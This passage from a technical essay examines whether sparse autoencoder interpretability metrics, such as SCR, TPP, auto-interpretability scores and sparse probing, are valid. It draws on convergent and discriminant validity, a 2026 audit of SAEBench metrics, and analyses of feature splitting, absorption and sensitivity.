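Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned part of this into a procedure for testing convergent and discriminant validity. A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with different methods of measuring the same attribute, and discriminant validity if it does not agree too closely with measures of other attributes. A researcher measures several attributes by several methods and tabulates all the correlations. Measurements of the same attribute by different methods should correlate more highly than measurements of different attributes, ideally even when the different attributes are measured by the same method.

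Their standard example of a discriminant failure is a 1930s test of social intelligence. Three of its subtests correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31, but they correlated as strongly or more strongly, up to 0.48, with subtests of ordinary mental alertness. There was therefore no sign that social intelligence was a separate ability.

Two measures can also agree because they use the same method. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings apparently reflected a general opinion of each child more than the specific trait. Campbell and Fiske call this method variance.

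The same explanation could account for agreement between Anthropic's metrics, since Claude is the judge in all of them. If Claude finds narrow or word-based latents easy to judge, all the scores will favour SAEs with many such latents. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Claude's interpretability scores correlate 0.75 with its ratings of how narrow the latents are, but only 0.35 with human ratings of interpretability. The metric would then look more like a measure of narrowness than of interpretability. Van der Ben and colleagues found sensitivity to pipeline choices, which makes such an effect plausible. Averaging over enough random draws of passages would remove the part of that sensitivity due to the draw, but it would not remove a bias in the judge.

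Convergent evidence is most persuasive when the methods have little in common. For a language model's judgement, an obvious counterpart is an intervention on the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, defines a necessity score for a component as

necessity = 1 − (performance without the component / performance with it)

If a model scores 80% on a task and 20% after researchers remove a component, the component's necessity is 0.75, the fraction of the score lost. If latents that Claude judges well also had high necessity for the behaviour their examples suggest, a quirk of Claude's could not easily explain the match. Low necessity would not refute a score meant to measure only describability, which is a different construct.

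### Applications to machine learning

Of several recent papers that bring these ideas to machine learning, *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) comes closest to the present problem. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a concept from a model's activations, and researchers usually judge it by accuracy. Klein shows that an accurate probe can also respond to a different concept. Let T be 1 if a review praises the service and 0 if not, and let N be 1 if it praises the food and 0 if not. One probe outputs T, and another outputs T + 0.5N. The second gives reviews that praise the service a score of 1 or 1.5 and all others 0 or 0.5, so both probes rank the reviews perfectly by service, even though the second also responds to praise for the food.

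The problem also appeared in real probes. Klein trained probes on data in which an unwanted attribute accompanied the concept 90% of the time, then edited texts to change only that attribute. Among one model's service probes with statistically equivalent accuracy, editing the opinion of the food moved the score by 54% to 83% of the gap between the two service classes, depending on the probe. Across the datasets, the rank correlation between accuracy and this sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to 0.38, so accuracy did not show which probes were less sensitive to the unwanted attribute. Training on data in which the attribute and the concept were uncorrelated removed most of the systematic effect. The edits were imperfect, and the two language models that screened them agreed poorly to moderately, but the results held under different ways of filtering the edits.

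Training checks have the same weakness as Klein's correlated data. Interpretability (if it improves) improves along with its correlates, so a metric that responds to a mixture of them can pass every check. Separating them would require SAEs in which a correlate changes and interpretability does not. Klein calls passing such tests "necessary evidence, not construct validity", since each test rules out only the unwanted attribute it checks for. His experiments did not cover SAE latents.

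*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) tested 56 AI benchmarks for convergent and discriminant validity. It acknowledges that a single dimension of general ability may drive scores on many of them, whatever they are supposed to measure. SAE metrics could have a similar problem. In a set of SAEs that range from barely trained to finished, almost everything improves at once, so unrelated metrics will correlate. The fall from 0.44 to 0.08 in Chanin's comparison fits this explanation, though noise could also produce it, because similar SAEs differ only slightly.

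*The Proxy Presumption* (2026) recommends a "Validity Card" that reports several kinds of evidence for measures that social scientists build from text embeddings. It considers evidence most diagnostic when it tests whether a score is distinct from nuisances such as topic and style, and whether the score adds information beyond them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that measurement choices are part of the evidence for any claim about a model's mechanisms. It notes that the results of activation patching, in which researchers swap activations between runs of a model, can depend on the evaluation metric and on how the inputs were corrupted.

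Psychology offers good ideas here, but its practice is not a good model. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Interpretability researchers have some advantages, since they can retrain, randomise and edit the systems they study. They can also build artificial data with known features, as Chanin did to test several SAE metrics. Chanin did not test the auto-interpretability score this way, because the score needs natural-language text and the artificial features have no meaning to describe.

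## Two concept-removal metrics that passed the training check and later failed it

SCR and TPP, two of the metrics in SAEBench, passed a training check when their developers introduced them in November 2024. In May 2026, Chanin ran a longer check and found that at some settings both scores fall during most of training. The two results are compatible, and the differences between the studies explain a good deal about how much evidence a pass provides.

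Both metrics come from *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024). They test whether an SAE keeps separate concepts in separate latents. This separation is useful for tasks such as stopping a classifier from relying on gender, which requires latents that carry gender and little else.

### How SCR works

SCR automates an earlier method called SHIFT, in which a person looks through the latents that influence a classifier and deletes those that are irrelevant to its task. One version of the test uses professional biographies with labels for profession and gender. It has four steps:

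1. Collect a biased set of texts that contains only male professors and female nurses.
2. Train a linear classifier on the language model's activations for these texts. Profession and gender always coincide here, so the classifier learns a mixture of the two.
3. Find the N latents most closely linked to the unwanted concept, say gender, and delete them by setting them to zero.
4. Test the classifier on a balanced set that also includes female professors and male nurses. If the deleted latents carried gender and little else, the classifier should now be better at recognising professions.

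To choose the latents in step 3, the procedure gives each one an attribution score:

attribution = (d · p) × (m₁ − m₀)

Here d is the latent's direction, p is the weight vector of a classifier for the unwanted concept, and m₁ and m₀ are the latent's mean activations on texts with and without that concept. Suppose each unit of a latent's activation adds 0.5 to the classifier's output, and the latent averages 2.0 on texts about women and 0.4 on texts about men. Its attribution is 0.5 × (2.0 − 0.4) = 0.8. A latent with the same mean activation on both kinds of text gets zero, however strongly it affects the classifier.

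The final score is the share of the possible improvement that the deletion achieves:

SCR = (accuracy after deletion − accuracy before) / (ideal accuracy − accuracy before)

The ideal accuracy comes from a classifier trained directly on the wanted concept. If accuracy is 0.60 before deletion and 0.81 after, and the ideal classifier reaches 0.95, SCR is (0.81 − 0.60)/(0.95 − 0.60) = 0.6. A negative score means the deletion lowered the classifier's accuracy.

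The concept to remove can be either gender or profession. On Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, the biased classifiers relied mostly on profession, so the team deleted profession latents and checked whether accuracy on gender improved. With the best SAE for professors and nurses, accuracy on gender rose from 64% to 83%, while accuracy on profession fell from 86% to 65%.

### How TPP works

TPP extends the idea to data without a built-in bias. It trains one classifier for each of several classes in a dataset, such as accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers. It then deletes the N latents with the highest attribution for one class and measures how much accuracy each classifier loses. If the SAE is good, the classifier for the targeted class should lose a lot of accuracy and the others almost none.

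Write Dᵢⱼ for the accuracy that the classifier for class j loses when the latents for class i are deleted. The 2024 paper and SAEBench combine these drops differently:

2024 version: TPP = max Dᵢᵢ − max Dᵢⱼ (i ≠ j)

SAEBench version: TPP = mean Dᵢᵢ − mean Dᵢⱼ (i ≠ j)

(Both papers print the differences with the opposite sign, which would give good SAEs negative scores. The scores they report only make sense as drops.)

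The change from maximums to means can alter the score. Suppose that for three classes the targeted drops are 0.20, 0.10 and 0.06, and that the six side effects on other classes average 0.02, with a largest value of 0.05. The 2024 version uses only the largest drop and the largest side effect, which gives 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15. The SAEBench version averages over every class, which gives 0.12 − 0.02 = 0.10. The mean is probably the better choice, but a check on one version does not necessarily apply to the other.

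### The 2024 validation

Karvonen and colleagues trained standard and TopK SAEs on 200 million tokens, using activations from Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-70M. They also used existing JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma. For their main results, they used layer 19 of Gemma and deleted up to 50 latents per concept, after a language model had screened the latents. They checked whether each score improved over training and whether it had a single peak as L0 changed. The second check makes sense if an SAE can be either too sparse to represent every concept or too dense to keep concepts apart.

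On average, both scores rose over training. SCR, which the paper also calls the SHIFT score, reached 85% of its final value within the first 10% of training, or 20 million tokens. TPP reached 80% of its final value by the same point on TopK SAEs, but not until 31% of training on standard SAEs.

SCR also had a single peak for TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, at an L0 between 20 and 100. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues found that TPP scores were instead best at an L0 above 400, although researchers typically use 20 to 200. They left the reason for later work. The SCR peak is not very strong evidence, because a denser SAE may spread a concept over more latents than the test deletes, which would lower the score at high L0 even if the latents were individually good.

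Another problem is how the team chose N, the number of latents to delete. Nobody knows how many latents a good SAE should use for a concept, so the team increased N until the scores of different SAEs differed significantly. The paper then reports that both metrics clearly separate TopK and JumpReLU SAEs from standard ones. Choosing N this way guaranteed to some extent that some SAEs would score differently, but it didn't determine which designs would score better.

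The screening was meant to ensure that the deleted latents were interpretable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet received each latent's top five text examples and the tokens it promotes, and rated its relation to each concept from 0 to 4. The team labelled 60 examples by hand, looked at the disagreements and revised the prompt. Agreement then reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

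κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If chance agreement were 50%, these values would correspond to raw agreement of 72% and 79%. The team regarded anything above 0.4 as reasonable. The paper mentions no fresh examples for the final comparison, so the values may be slightly too high. They also measure agreement only on whether a latent is related to a concept, which is an easier question than whether a written description predicts the latent's activity.

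The screening hid a weakness in TPP. Without it, an untrained standard SAE scored relatively well. The team attributed this to density, since about 9,000 of the SAE's latents were active at once, compared with 2,304 numbers in the activation itself. Once training made the SAE sparser, the scores with and without screening began to agree. Overall, they correlated at 0.88 for TPP and 0.81 for SCR. Karvonen and colleagues cited this strong correlation when they left the language-model screening out of SAEBench, which also avoided the model's cost and possible biases. Omitting it was reasonable for ordinary SAEs, but it removed the safeguard for dense, untrained ones, the only case where the team had seen the screening matter.

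For SAEBench's training check, Karvonen and colleagues measured TopK and ReLU SAEs with about 16,000 latents at 0, 5, 15, 50, 150 and 500 million training tokens. Many metrics reached most of their final value by 50 million tokens and improved slowly afterwards, so the training curves showed little sign of a problem.

### The 2026 audit

Chanin, who co-authored SAEBench, audited six of its metrics: SCR, TPP, the auto-interpretability score, RAVEL and two versions of sparse probing. RAVEL tests whether changing the latents can alter one fact about an entity (the country Paris is in) without altering another (the language people speak there). The original version of sparse probing uses five datasets, while the newer one, sae-probes, uses 113 and chooses its classifier settings by cross-validation, meaning by performance on held-out parts of the training data.

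The audit sets five requirements for a metric:

- It should rise with the true quality of an SAE wherever that is known, as in artificial data.
- It should increase through training.
- It should give nearly the same score when someone repeats the evaluation with another random seed.
- It should separate different SAEs by clearly more than it fluctuates between snapshots of one SAE.
- It should rank SAEs the same way under settings that are supposed to be interchangeable, such as the number of deleted latents.

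Chanin measured repeat-run noise by evaluating the same 65,000-latent SAE five times, so any difference between runs came from the metric. The table shows some of the results.

| Metric | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 deleted latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
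| TPP, 50 deleted latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last column gives the difference that two SAEs' scores must exceed before a single evaluation of each is good evidence that one is better. It is about 3.93 times the standard deviation. That factor is √2, because a comparison involves two noisy scores, multiplied by 2.78, the usual statistical cut-off when the noise is estimated from five runs.

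TPP fares worst. With ten latents deleted, its mean score was 0.025 with a standard deviation of 0.010, which implies a threshold of about 0.04, larger than the score itself. Repeated runs on three other SAEs, two of them for other language models, gave broadly similar results. Running TPP only once per SAE at this setting therefore provides very little information.

### What happened during training

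For the training check, Chanin trained four SAEs with 32,768 latents each on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Two were BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens, so the number of active latents can vary between tokens. The other two were Matryoshka SAEs, in which smaller sets of latents nested inside the full dictionary must also reconstruct the activations on their own. One SAE of each type averaged 50 active latents per token, and the other averaged 100. Training ran for 1.5 billion tokens, with 28 snapshots per SAE.

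The next table shows the change in TPP per billion tokens, estimated by fitting a straight line to the scores after the first 100 million tokens.

| SAE | 10 deleted latents | 50 deleted latents | 500 deleted latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, 50 active | +0.010 | −0.048 | −0.030 |
| BatchTopK, 100 active | +0.028 | −0.029 | −0.062 |
| Matryoshka, 50 active | +0.025 | −0.021 | −0.026 |
| Matryoshka, 100 active | +0.039 | −0.021 | −0.046 |

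TPP rose on every SAE with ten deleted latents and fell on every SAE with 50 or more. SCR fell on both BatchTopK SAEs even with ten, which Chanin treats as the standard setting, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. It did not fall on the Matryoshka SAEs at that setting, but it did with 50 or more. (SAEBench's main results use 20 deleted latents instead of ten. SCR fell on the BatchTopK SAEs at that setting too, and TPP fell on one of the four SAEs.)

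Over the remaining 1.4 billion tokens, SCR fell by about 0.09 on one BatchTopK SAE and 0.05 on the other, both more than the 0.031 that repeat-run noise could easily produce. TPP with 50 deleted latents fell by between 0.03 and 0.07, which is below its noise threshold of 0.083, so a comparison of two single snapshots could have missed the decline. The evidence that it is real comes from the slope, which is negative on all four SAEs, with more than 20 snapshots each, and stays negative with 100 and 500 deleted latents.

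The other results make it less likely that something had gone wrong with the SAEs. Reconstruction, both versions of sparse probing, the auto-interpretability score and RAVEL's main score all improved as training went on.

### How both training results can hold

The two studies mostly looked at different parts of training. The 2024 checkpoints were at 0, 2, 20, 62 and 200 million tokens. The slopes in the 2026 audit begin at 100 million, so only the last 2024 checkpoint falls inside the audit's range.

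A hypothetical score that climbs from zero to 0.30 over the first 100 million tokens and then loses 0.05 per billion would stand at 0.295 after 200 million tokens and 0.23 after 1.5 billion. The same score would rise and level off across the 2024 checkpoints, but a line fitted from 100 million tokens onwards would show it falling.

SAEBench's own check reached 500 million tokens, but only two of its six checkpoints came after 100 million. Even at the fastest decline the audit found for TPP with 20 deleted latents, the score would have dropped by 0.006 between those two checkpoints, which is well within the metric's noise.

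The studies differ in several other ways:

| | 2024 validation | 2026 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Layer of Gemma-2-2B | 19 | 12 |
| SAEs followed through training | Standard and TopK | BatchTopK and Matryoshka |
| Training tokens | 200 million | 1.5 billion |
| Deleted latents | Up to 50 | 2 to 500 |
| Screening by a language model | Yes, in the main results | No |
| TPP formula | Largest drops | Average drops |

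The two studies examined different SAE designs, and neither reports training curves for a second layer of Gemma or for both TPP formulas, so it is unclear how much the differences in layer, formula and SAE design contributed. The number of deleted latents cannot by itself explain the disagreement over TPP, because the 2024 study reported an increase with up to 50 deleted latents and the audit reported a decline with exactly 50. Within the audit, though, whether TPP rises or falls clearly depends on the number deleted.

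The audit leaves out the untrained snapshot, and its slopes also exclude the first 100 million tokens of training. The declines therefore show that a partly trained SAE can score higher than the same SAE after more training. Chanin writes that they imply an untrained SAE is better than a trained one, which the analysis did not test. The declines still reveal a serious fault in the metrics, since researchers compare trained SAEs far more often than untrained ones.

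Chanin does not explain the decline in the main text or the appendices. One possible explanation, which does not fit the TPP results, is that latents become more specific with training. Each concept would then be spread over more latents, and deleting a fixed number of them would remove less of it. Scores should therefore fall most when the test deletes few latents, but TPP shows the opposite pattern. Karvonen and colleagues proposed a similar explanation for why SCR often falls in larger dictionaries.

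Alternatively, training may concentrate concepts in fewer latents, so a test that deletes 50 removes many that are unrelated to the concept. This fits TPP's pattern better, but it does not explain why SCR fell on the BatchTopK SAEs even when the test deleted only two latents. Reporting the targeted drops and the side effects separately would show whether TPP falls because the deletions affect the intended class less or the other classes more.

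The metrics may also be right, and long training may really make these SAEs worse at isolating professions or product categories. The training curves alone cannot rule this out, even though most other scores improved. To judge the metrics without assuming anything about training, Chanin needed SAEs whose quality was already known.

### A test with known features

Chanin used SynthSAEBench-16k, an artificial substitute for a language model's activations. It has 16,384 features, each with a random direction. About two-thirds belong to small hierarchies in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, much as "pig" implies "mammal". To produce an activation, the program selects some features, multiplies each one's direction by a random strength and adds the results. SAEs train on these sums without access to the list of features.

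The test used 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each, spanning five designs at seven levels of sparsity. Two scores measure how well each SAE recovered the features. The direction score pairs every latent with a different feature and averages how closely their directions match. The activity score measures whether each latent is active at the same times as its best-matching feature. Chanin counted a metric as successful if it tracked either score, a fairly lenient standard.

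The audit also included a perfect dictionary, made from the true directions and activations of the 4,096 most frequent features. A valid metric should rank it first or nearly first.

With ten deleted latents, SCR had a respectable rank correlation of 0.65 with the direction score across the trained SAEs, but it ranked the perfect dictionary below 11 of those 35 SAEs. The fixed number of deletions may explain this, although the audit does not test it. In a perfect dictionary, one or two latents carry the unwanted concept, so deleting ten removes at least eight that have other uses.

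SCR became a much worse metric when more latents were deleted. Its correlation with the direction score was −0.31 with 50 deleted latents and −0.64 with 500, so better SAEs tended to get lower scores. The 2024 team had deleted up to 50 latents in its main validation. SCR's ranking also depended on how many examples the classifier trained on at a time. Raising that number from the usual 16 to 64 lowered SCR's correlation with the direction score from 0.79 to 0.54 in a slightly larger set of dictionaries.

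TPP with ten deleted latents had almost no correlation with the direction score (−0.03) and a strong negative correlation with the activity score (−0.69). Its correlation with the direction score rose to 0.42 when the test used features too rare for the SAEs to be expected to learn. Chanin included these features as a control and expected no correlation.

TPP's failure is less certain than the audit's summary implies. Chanin repeated the test on three variants of the artificial data, in which features were active more often, less often or with more variable strength. On these variants, TPP's correlations with the direction score were between 0.65 and 0.77. Each comparison had only nine dictionaries, including the perfect one and three deliberately broken ones, so it was easier than ranking ordinary SAEs. The results still suggest that TPP's failure depends partly on the data.

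The same caution applies to SCR, whose correlation among trained SAEs ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across the variants. Chanin argues that noise in the choice of tasks cannot explain so wide a range, but each correlation comes from five SAEs and one random draw of tasks. Even unrelated rankings of five items often correlate at 0.5 or −0.5. The ranking of the perfect dictionary is better evidence against SCR because it does not depend on these small samples.

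Sparse probing did best. In the main data, its correlation with the direction score reached 0.87 when the task was to detect a combination of features using 16 latents. When the task was to detect a single feature, almost every SAE scored above 0.99 with 16 latents, although their direction scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so the metric was of little use for ranking them.

### Damaged SAEs and rankings of similar ones

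SCR and TPP did better in a different test, in which Chanin damaged an SAE for Gemma by shuffling the directions in its decoder. Each latent was still active on the same text but pointed in the wrong direction. SCR fell from 0.208 to about zero, as it should. The auto-interpretability score stayed at 0.790, and both versions of sparse probing were also unaffected, because these metrics use only the latents' activity.

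TPP fell from 0.046 to 0.004, and the audit counts this as a pass well outside the noise. That seems generous, because the drop is only about 1.4 times the standard deviation over three runs on the intact SAE (0.029).

SCR can therefore detect a shuffled decoder, a gross fault that the auto-interpretability score misses completely. But SCR fails the training check and the auto-interpretability score passes it, so a team that kept only metrics with rising training curves would have discarded SCR.

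Small differences between SAEs were hard to detect with nearly every metric. Among the four SAEs from the long training run, the spread in reconstruction error was 14 times its fluctuation between snapshots. The same ratio was between 5 and 7 for sae-probes, but only 1.8 for the auto-interpretability score and below 2 for TPP with ten deleted latents.

Chanin then trained four variants of one Matryoshka design, each from three random starting points. Agreement between metrics nearly vanished on these similar SAEs, and even closely related settings disagreed. For example, sparse probing with one latent and with ten had a rank correlation of −0.4. Nine of the 34 scores picked a different best variant in each of the three training runs. Random choices among four variants would produce about 13 such scores, so the count is evidence only that many metrics had no detectable preference.

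TPP with 500 deleted latents was an exception. Its rankings of the four variants correlated at 0.87 on average between training runs, among the highest values in the audit, and its repeat-run noise was modest. Yet its score fell throughout training. A researcher who checked only consistency would have rated it one of the best metrics available.

### How far the verdict reaches

Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP and report sae-probes instead, along with reconstruction. The evidence against both metrics is strong when 50 or more latents are deleted, but more mixed when ten are. With ten, SCR tracked the direction score in the main artificial data, but it scored the perfect dictionary too low and fell during training on two SAEs. TPP rose during training, but it was so noisy that the increase would be hard to use.

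The audit's limits affect its findings about the metrics that passed as well as those that failed. All the training curves come from one layer of one language model. The four SAEs in the long run were each trained from a single random starting point, and the shorter runs may have stopped before the SAEs had settled. The artificial data are only one guess at how a language model organises its features. In two of the variants, for example, sparse probing no longer performed well on features the SAEs had not learned.

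The biggest gap is that the test with known features could not cover the auto-interpretability score or RAVEL. In the audit, the auto-interpretability score had low repeat-run noise and rose through training. Neither result shows that the score tracks the features a model uses. SCR and TPP also had rising training curves in 2024, and they later failed the training check.

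## Whether larger dictionaries and lower loss mean more interpretable features

Two of the usual checks on interpretability metrics compare them with dictionary size and evaluation loss, on the assumption that latents become more interpretable as an SAE gets larger and as its loss falls. Anthropic's team held the assumption about loss as a "strong prior". Later measurements support both assumptions for some senses of "interpretable" and contradict them for others.

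### The case for size and for loss

A small SAE does not have enough latents for every concept, and training spends most of them on common ones. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, demonstrated this on artificial data with 800 known features in ten groups of 80. The most common group appeared ten times as often as the rarest. They trained an SAE with only 80 latents and found that the number it devoted to group i was roughly

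80 × pᵢ^1.34 / Σⱼ pⱼ^1.34

where pᵢ is the group's share of the data. By this formula the most common group gets about 36 latents and the rarest gets fewer than two. A larger dictionary leaves more room for the rare groups. Nobody knows how the concepts in a language model are distributed, but word frequencies are similarly skewed, so anyone who hopes to find a latent for an obscure disease has a good reason to train a large SAE.

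SAEBench (Karvonen et al.) compared dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents trained on real models. Loss recovered and auto-interpretability scores generally rose with dictionary size in all seven SAE designs tested. Every SAE had the same amount of training data, so longer training cannot explain the increase.

The argument for loss is partly practical. In an April 2024 update, a few months before the evaluations described above, Lindsey and colleagues called the training loss "a useful proxy" for the quality of an SAE. The compute that an SAE needs grows with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps, so a team with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger SAE and a longer run. It can pick the combination that gives the lowest loss. The update also describes a new training procedure that the team designed to lower the loss. Their earlier procedure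 often produced dead or near-duplicate latents in large SAEs. With the new one, fewer than 1% of latents were dead, and the loss fell consistently as dictionaries grew to several million latents. Dead and duplicate latents are obvious faults, so in this case a lower loss did go with a better dictionary.

The team also wrote that the proxy's relationship to the usefulness of latents "is imperfect and may break down at sufficient scale". Losses with different sparsity weights λ are not comparable, so the team could not use the loss to decide how sparse an SAE should be, and chose λ by how useful the resulting latents were. Two SAEs with nearly the same loss can also differ a lot. In some cases, halving the number of latents and training for twice as long changed the squared error and the penalty by less than 1% but reduced L0 by 30%.

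### Feature splitting

A larger dictionary often replaces one general latent with several specific ones. Researchers call this feature splitting. For example, a small SAE might have a latent that responds to numbers, while a larger one has ten latents, one for each digit.

Splitting can raise an auto-interpretability score without making the SAE easier to understand. Suppose the number latent has a few quirks, such as not firing on years, so a scorer given the explanation "numbers" is right 85% of the time. The ten digit latents that replace it are simpler, and the scorer is right 98% of the time about each. The SAE also has nine other latents, which each score 75%. Before the split, the average score is (0.85 + 9 × 0.75)/10 = 0.76. Afterwards it is (10 × 0.98 + 9 × 0.75)/19 = 0.87. The average rises partly because the digit latents score higher and partly because one concept is now counted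 ten times.

A reader who wants to know how the model handles numbers now has to find ten latents, read ten descriptions and realise that they belong together. The average score does not reflect this extra work, because it measures only how predictable each latent is.

If the model treats 7 differently from 8, ten digit latents describe its behaviour more faithfully than one does. Splitting is a problem when the model uses the general concept of a digit and the SAE no longer has a latent for it.

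### Feature absorption

Feature absorption is harder to defend. It causes the S-word latent described earlier to miss some words that more specific latents have taken over. For example, a latent for the word "short" can include the S direction, which leaves the general latent inactive on that word. Someone who reads the general latent's top examples will see a clean pattern of S-words and have no reason to suspect that "short" is missing.

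The training loss encourages a sparse autoencoder to merge a general feature into a more specific one. Suppose the model's activation on "short" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for the initial S and one for the word itself. Two latents, one for each direction, reconstruct it perfectly with activations of 1 each, and the sparsity penalty is 2λ. A single latent halfway between the two directions also reconstructs it perfectly, with an activation of √2, so the penalty falls to about 1.41λ and L0 falls from 2 to 1. The loss is lower, but the S latent no longer fires on "short", even though the word starts with S.

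Karvonen and colleagues measure absorption on first letters, where the right answer is known for every token. The original version of their test works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the model's activations to recognise tokens that start with a given letter.
2. Find the latent that best identifies the same tokens. If a further latent clearly improves the result, include it as well, so that ordinary splitting does not count as absorption.
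3. Look for tokens that the classifier gets right but the chosen latents miss.
4. Count a miss as absorption if another active latent points at least slightly in the classifier's direction and supplies at least 40% of its signal.

The later version also covers partial absorption and cases in which several latents share the blame.

Absorption got worse with dictionary size in every design, although only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. Sparse probing scores with one latent barely changed with size, which is unsurprising because a latent with a few gaps is still a good detector. One that fires on 95% of S-words and nothing else is right 97.5% of the time on a balanced test. SCR also fell with size for most designs but generally rose for Matryoshka SAEs. The decline persisted when Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of deletions, which matters because a fixed number affects a smaller share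 of a larger dictionary. SCR later failed a longer training check, so the absorption results are better evidence, even though they concern only spelling.

Absorption scores can also improve without the features becoming more interpretable. In the first release of SAEBench, standard ReLU SAEs appeared to show less absorption than other designs. After the team improved its training procedure, the ReLU SAEs showed the most. Karvonen and colleagues think the earlier result was due to a high share of dead latents, which never fire and so cannot absorb anything.

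### Sensitivity falls as dictionaries grow

Absorption is one cause of a more general fault, low sensitivity. A latent's sensitivity is the probability that it fires on text of the kind it seems to represent. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 short excerpts that activate a latent, asked it to write ten similar texts, and counted how many activated the latent. This method does not use a written explanation of the latent, so a bad explanation cannot make a good latent look insensitive.

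The test covered 29 SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma models. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 latents and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million, so the share of misses roughly doubled, from about 7% to 14%. The decline remained after controlling for how often latents fire. Sensitivity also fell with size in all seven SAEBench designs, including Matryoshka, at an L0 of about 80. At a fixed size, SAEs with more active latents per token were somewhat more sensitive, which fits the idea that pressure towards a low L0 creates gaps.

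The language model may have written texts that did not match the examples. To test this, Tian and colleagues showed blinded raters, at least one of whom was an author, 62 generated texts that had failed to activate their latents. The raters called 79% of these indistinguishable from the latent's real examples, compared with 83% for genuine examples, and called only one unrelated. This is good evidence that the texts matched, but a latent might still respond to a subtle distinction that neither the language model nor the raters noticed. Such a latent would be hard for a reader to understand without being defective. Latents in larger dictionaries tend to be narrower, so this could account for part of the decline.

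The test also covers a smaller share of the larger dictionary. Tian and colleagues excluded latents that fired too rarely to provide 15 examples and latents that stopped firing when an example was shortened. This removed 51% of latents at the smaller size and 79% at the larger. The results therefore provide little evidence about rare latents, which are the main reason to want a large dictionary.

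Researchers would probably not notice low sensitivity from an auto-interpretability score. Suppose a concept occurs in one passage in a thousand and its latent misses it half the time. The chance that any of SAEBench's ten random test passages contains a missed occurrence is about 0.5%, and the passages that activate the latent cannot reveal a miss either. In the million-latent SAE that Tian and colleagues examined most closely, sensitivity and auto-interpretability correlated at only 0.24. Of the 1,347 latents with auto-interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) fired on half or fewer of the generated texts. Most latents with good scores were therefore also reasonably sensitive, but a researcher could not tell from the scores which ones were not.

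### Lower loss with worse latents

Wider SAEs of a given design reach a lower loss, but they also have more absorption and lower sensitivity. On these measures, larger dictionaries and lower loss both go with less interpretable features. Comparisons between designs, and between SAEs with different training data or sparsity, give further reasons to doubt that lower loss indicates more interpretable features.

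Matryoshka SAEs are the clearest example. At an L0 below 100, they recovered less of the language model's performance than BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU and Gated SAEs. Yet among SAEs with 65,000 latents and an L0 between 40 and 200, they did best on absorption, SCR, TPP and RAVEL, and best or nearly best on sparse probing. Their advantage in separating concepts grew with dictionary size. The nested sets of latents probably explain this, because if the smallest set has a latent for initial S but none for "short", the S latent must fire on "short".

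The ranking of other pairs of designs also depends on the metric. SAEs trained with P-annealing, which gradually changes the form of the sparsity penalty, had less absorption than Gated SAEs but recovered less performance. Matryoshka SAEs were often no better than the others above an L0 of 200, and their advantage on SCR did not appear on the small model Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that a model this small represents concepts such as professions too weakly to test.

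Anthropic's prior concerned changes within one design, so the Matryoshka result does not refute it. A Matryoshka SAE minimises a different loss, so slightly worse reconstruction is expected. But researchers often rank designs by how well they reconstruct at a given L0, and the result shows that this ranking can be a poor guide to which design keeps concepts separate.

An infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token, a limiting case that Karvonen and colleagues also use, would do very well on the standard loss even though it explains nothing. In the worked example from the first section, two latents reconstructed the activation (3.1, 5.5, 1.8) with a loss of 0.125. A single latent that points along this vector reconstructs it perfectly with a latent activation of 6.57, the vector's length, and a loss of 0.066.

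The same argument works for any activation. If every latent's direction has length 1, the activations of several latents add up to at least the length of the vector they produce together, so a single latent pointing in that vector's direction never has a larger penalty. No SAE can therefore have a lower standard loss than one with a latent for every possible direction. Real dictionaries are far from this limit, but the "short" latent that absorbs the initial S is a small step towards it.

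The choice of training data can also worsen an SAE's loss while raising its auto-interpretability score. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on a small part of the available activations, chosen either at random or to be as far apart as possible. The second method generally led to worse reconstruction, but it gave higher auto-interpretability scores in 79% of matched comparisons. It selects unusually large activations, and the paper does not establish why this raises the scores.

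Loss is also a poor basis for choosing sparsity. The loss of a TopK SAE is essentially its reconstruction error, which keeps falling as researchers allow more active latents, so minimising it would always favour a larger number. Song and colleagues found that, on artificial data, an SAE recovered the true features worse when the number of active latents was either too small or too large.

In another of their artificial tests, with only 16 true features, a standard SAE's match to those features peaked at 0.72 during training, then settled at 0.63 (1 is a perfect match). The loss presumably kept falling as the latents moved away from the true features, since training was still minimising it. A TopK SAE with the correct number of active latents reached 0.97. The example is tiny, but it shows that the problem can arise even when the SAE has enough latents for every feature.

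### Whether the same latents appear again

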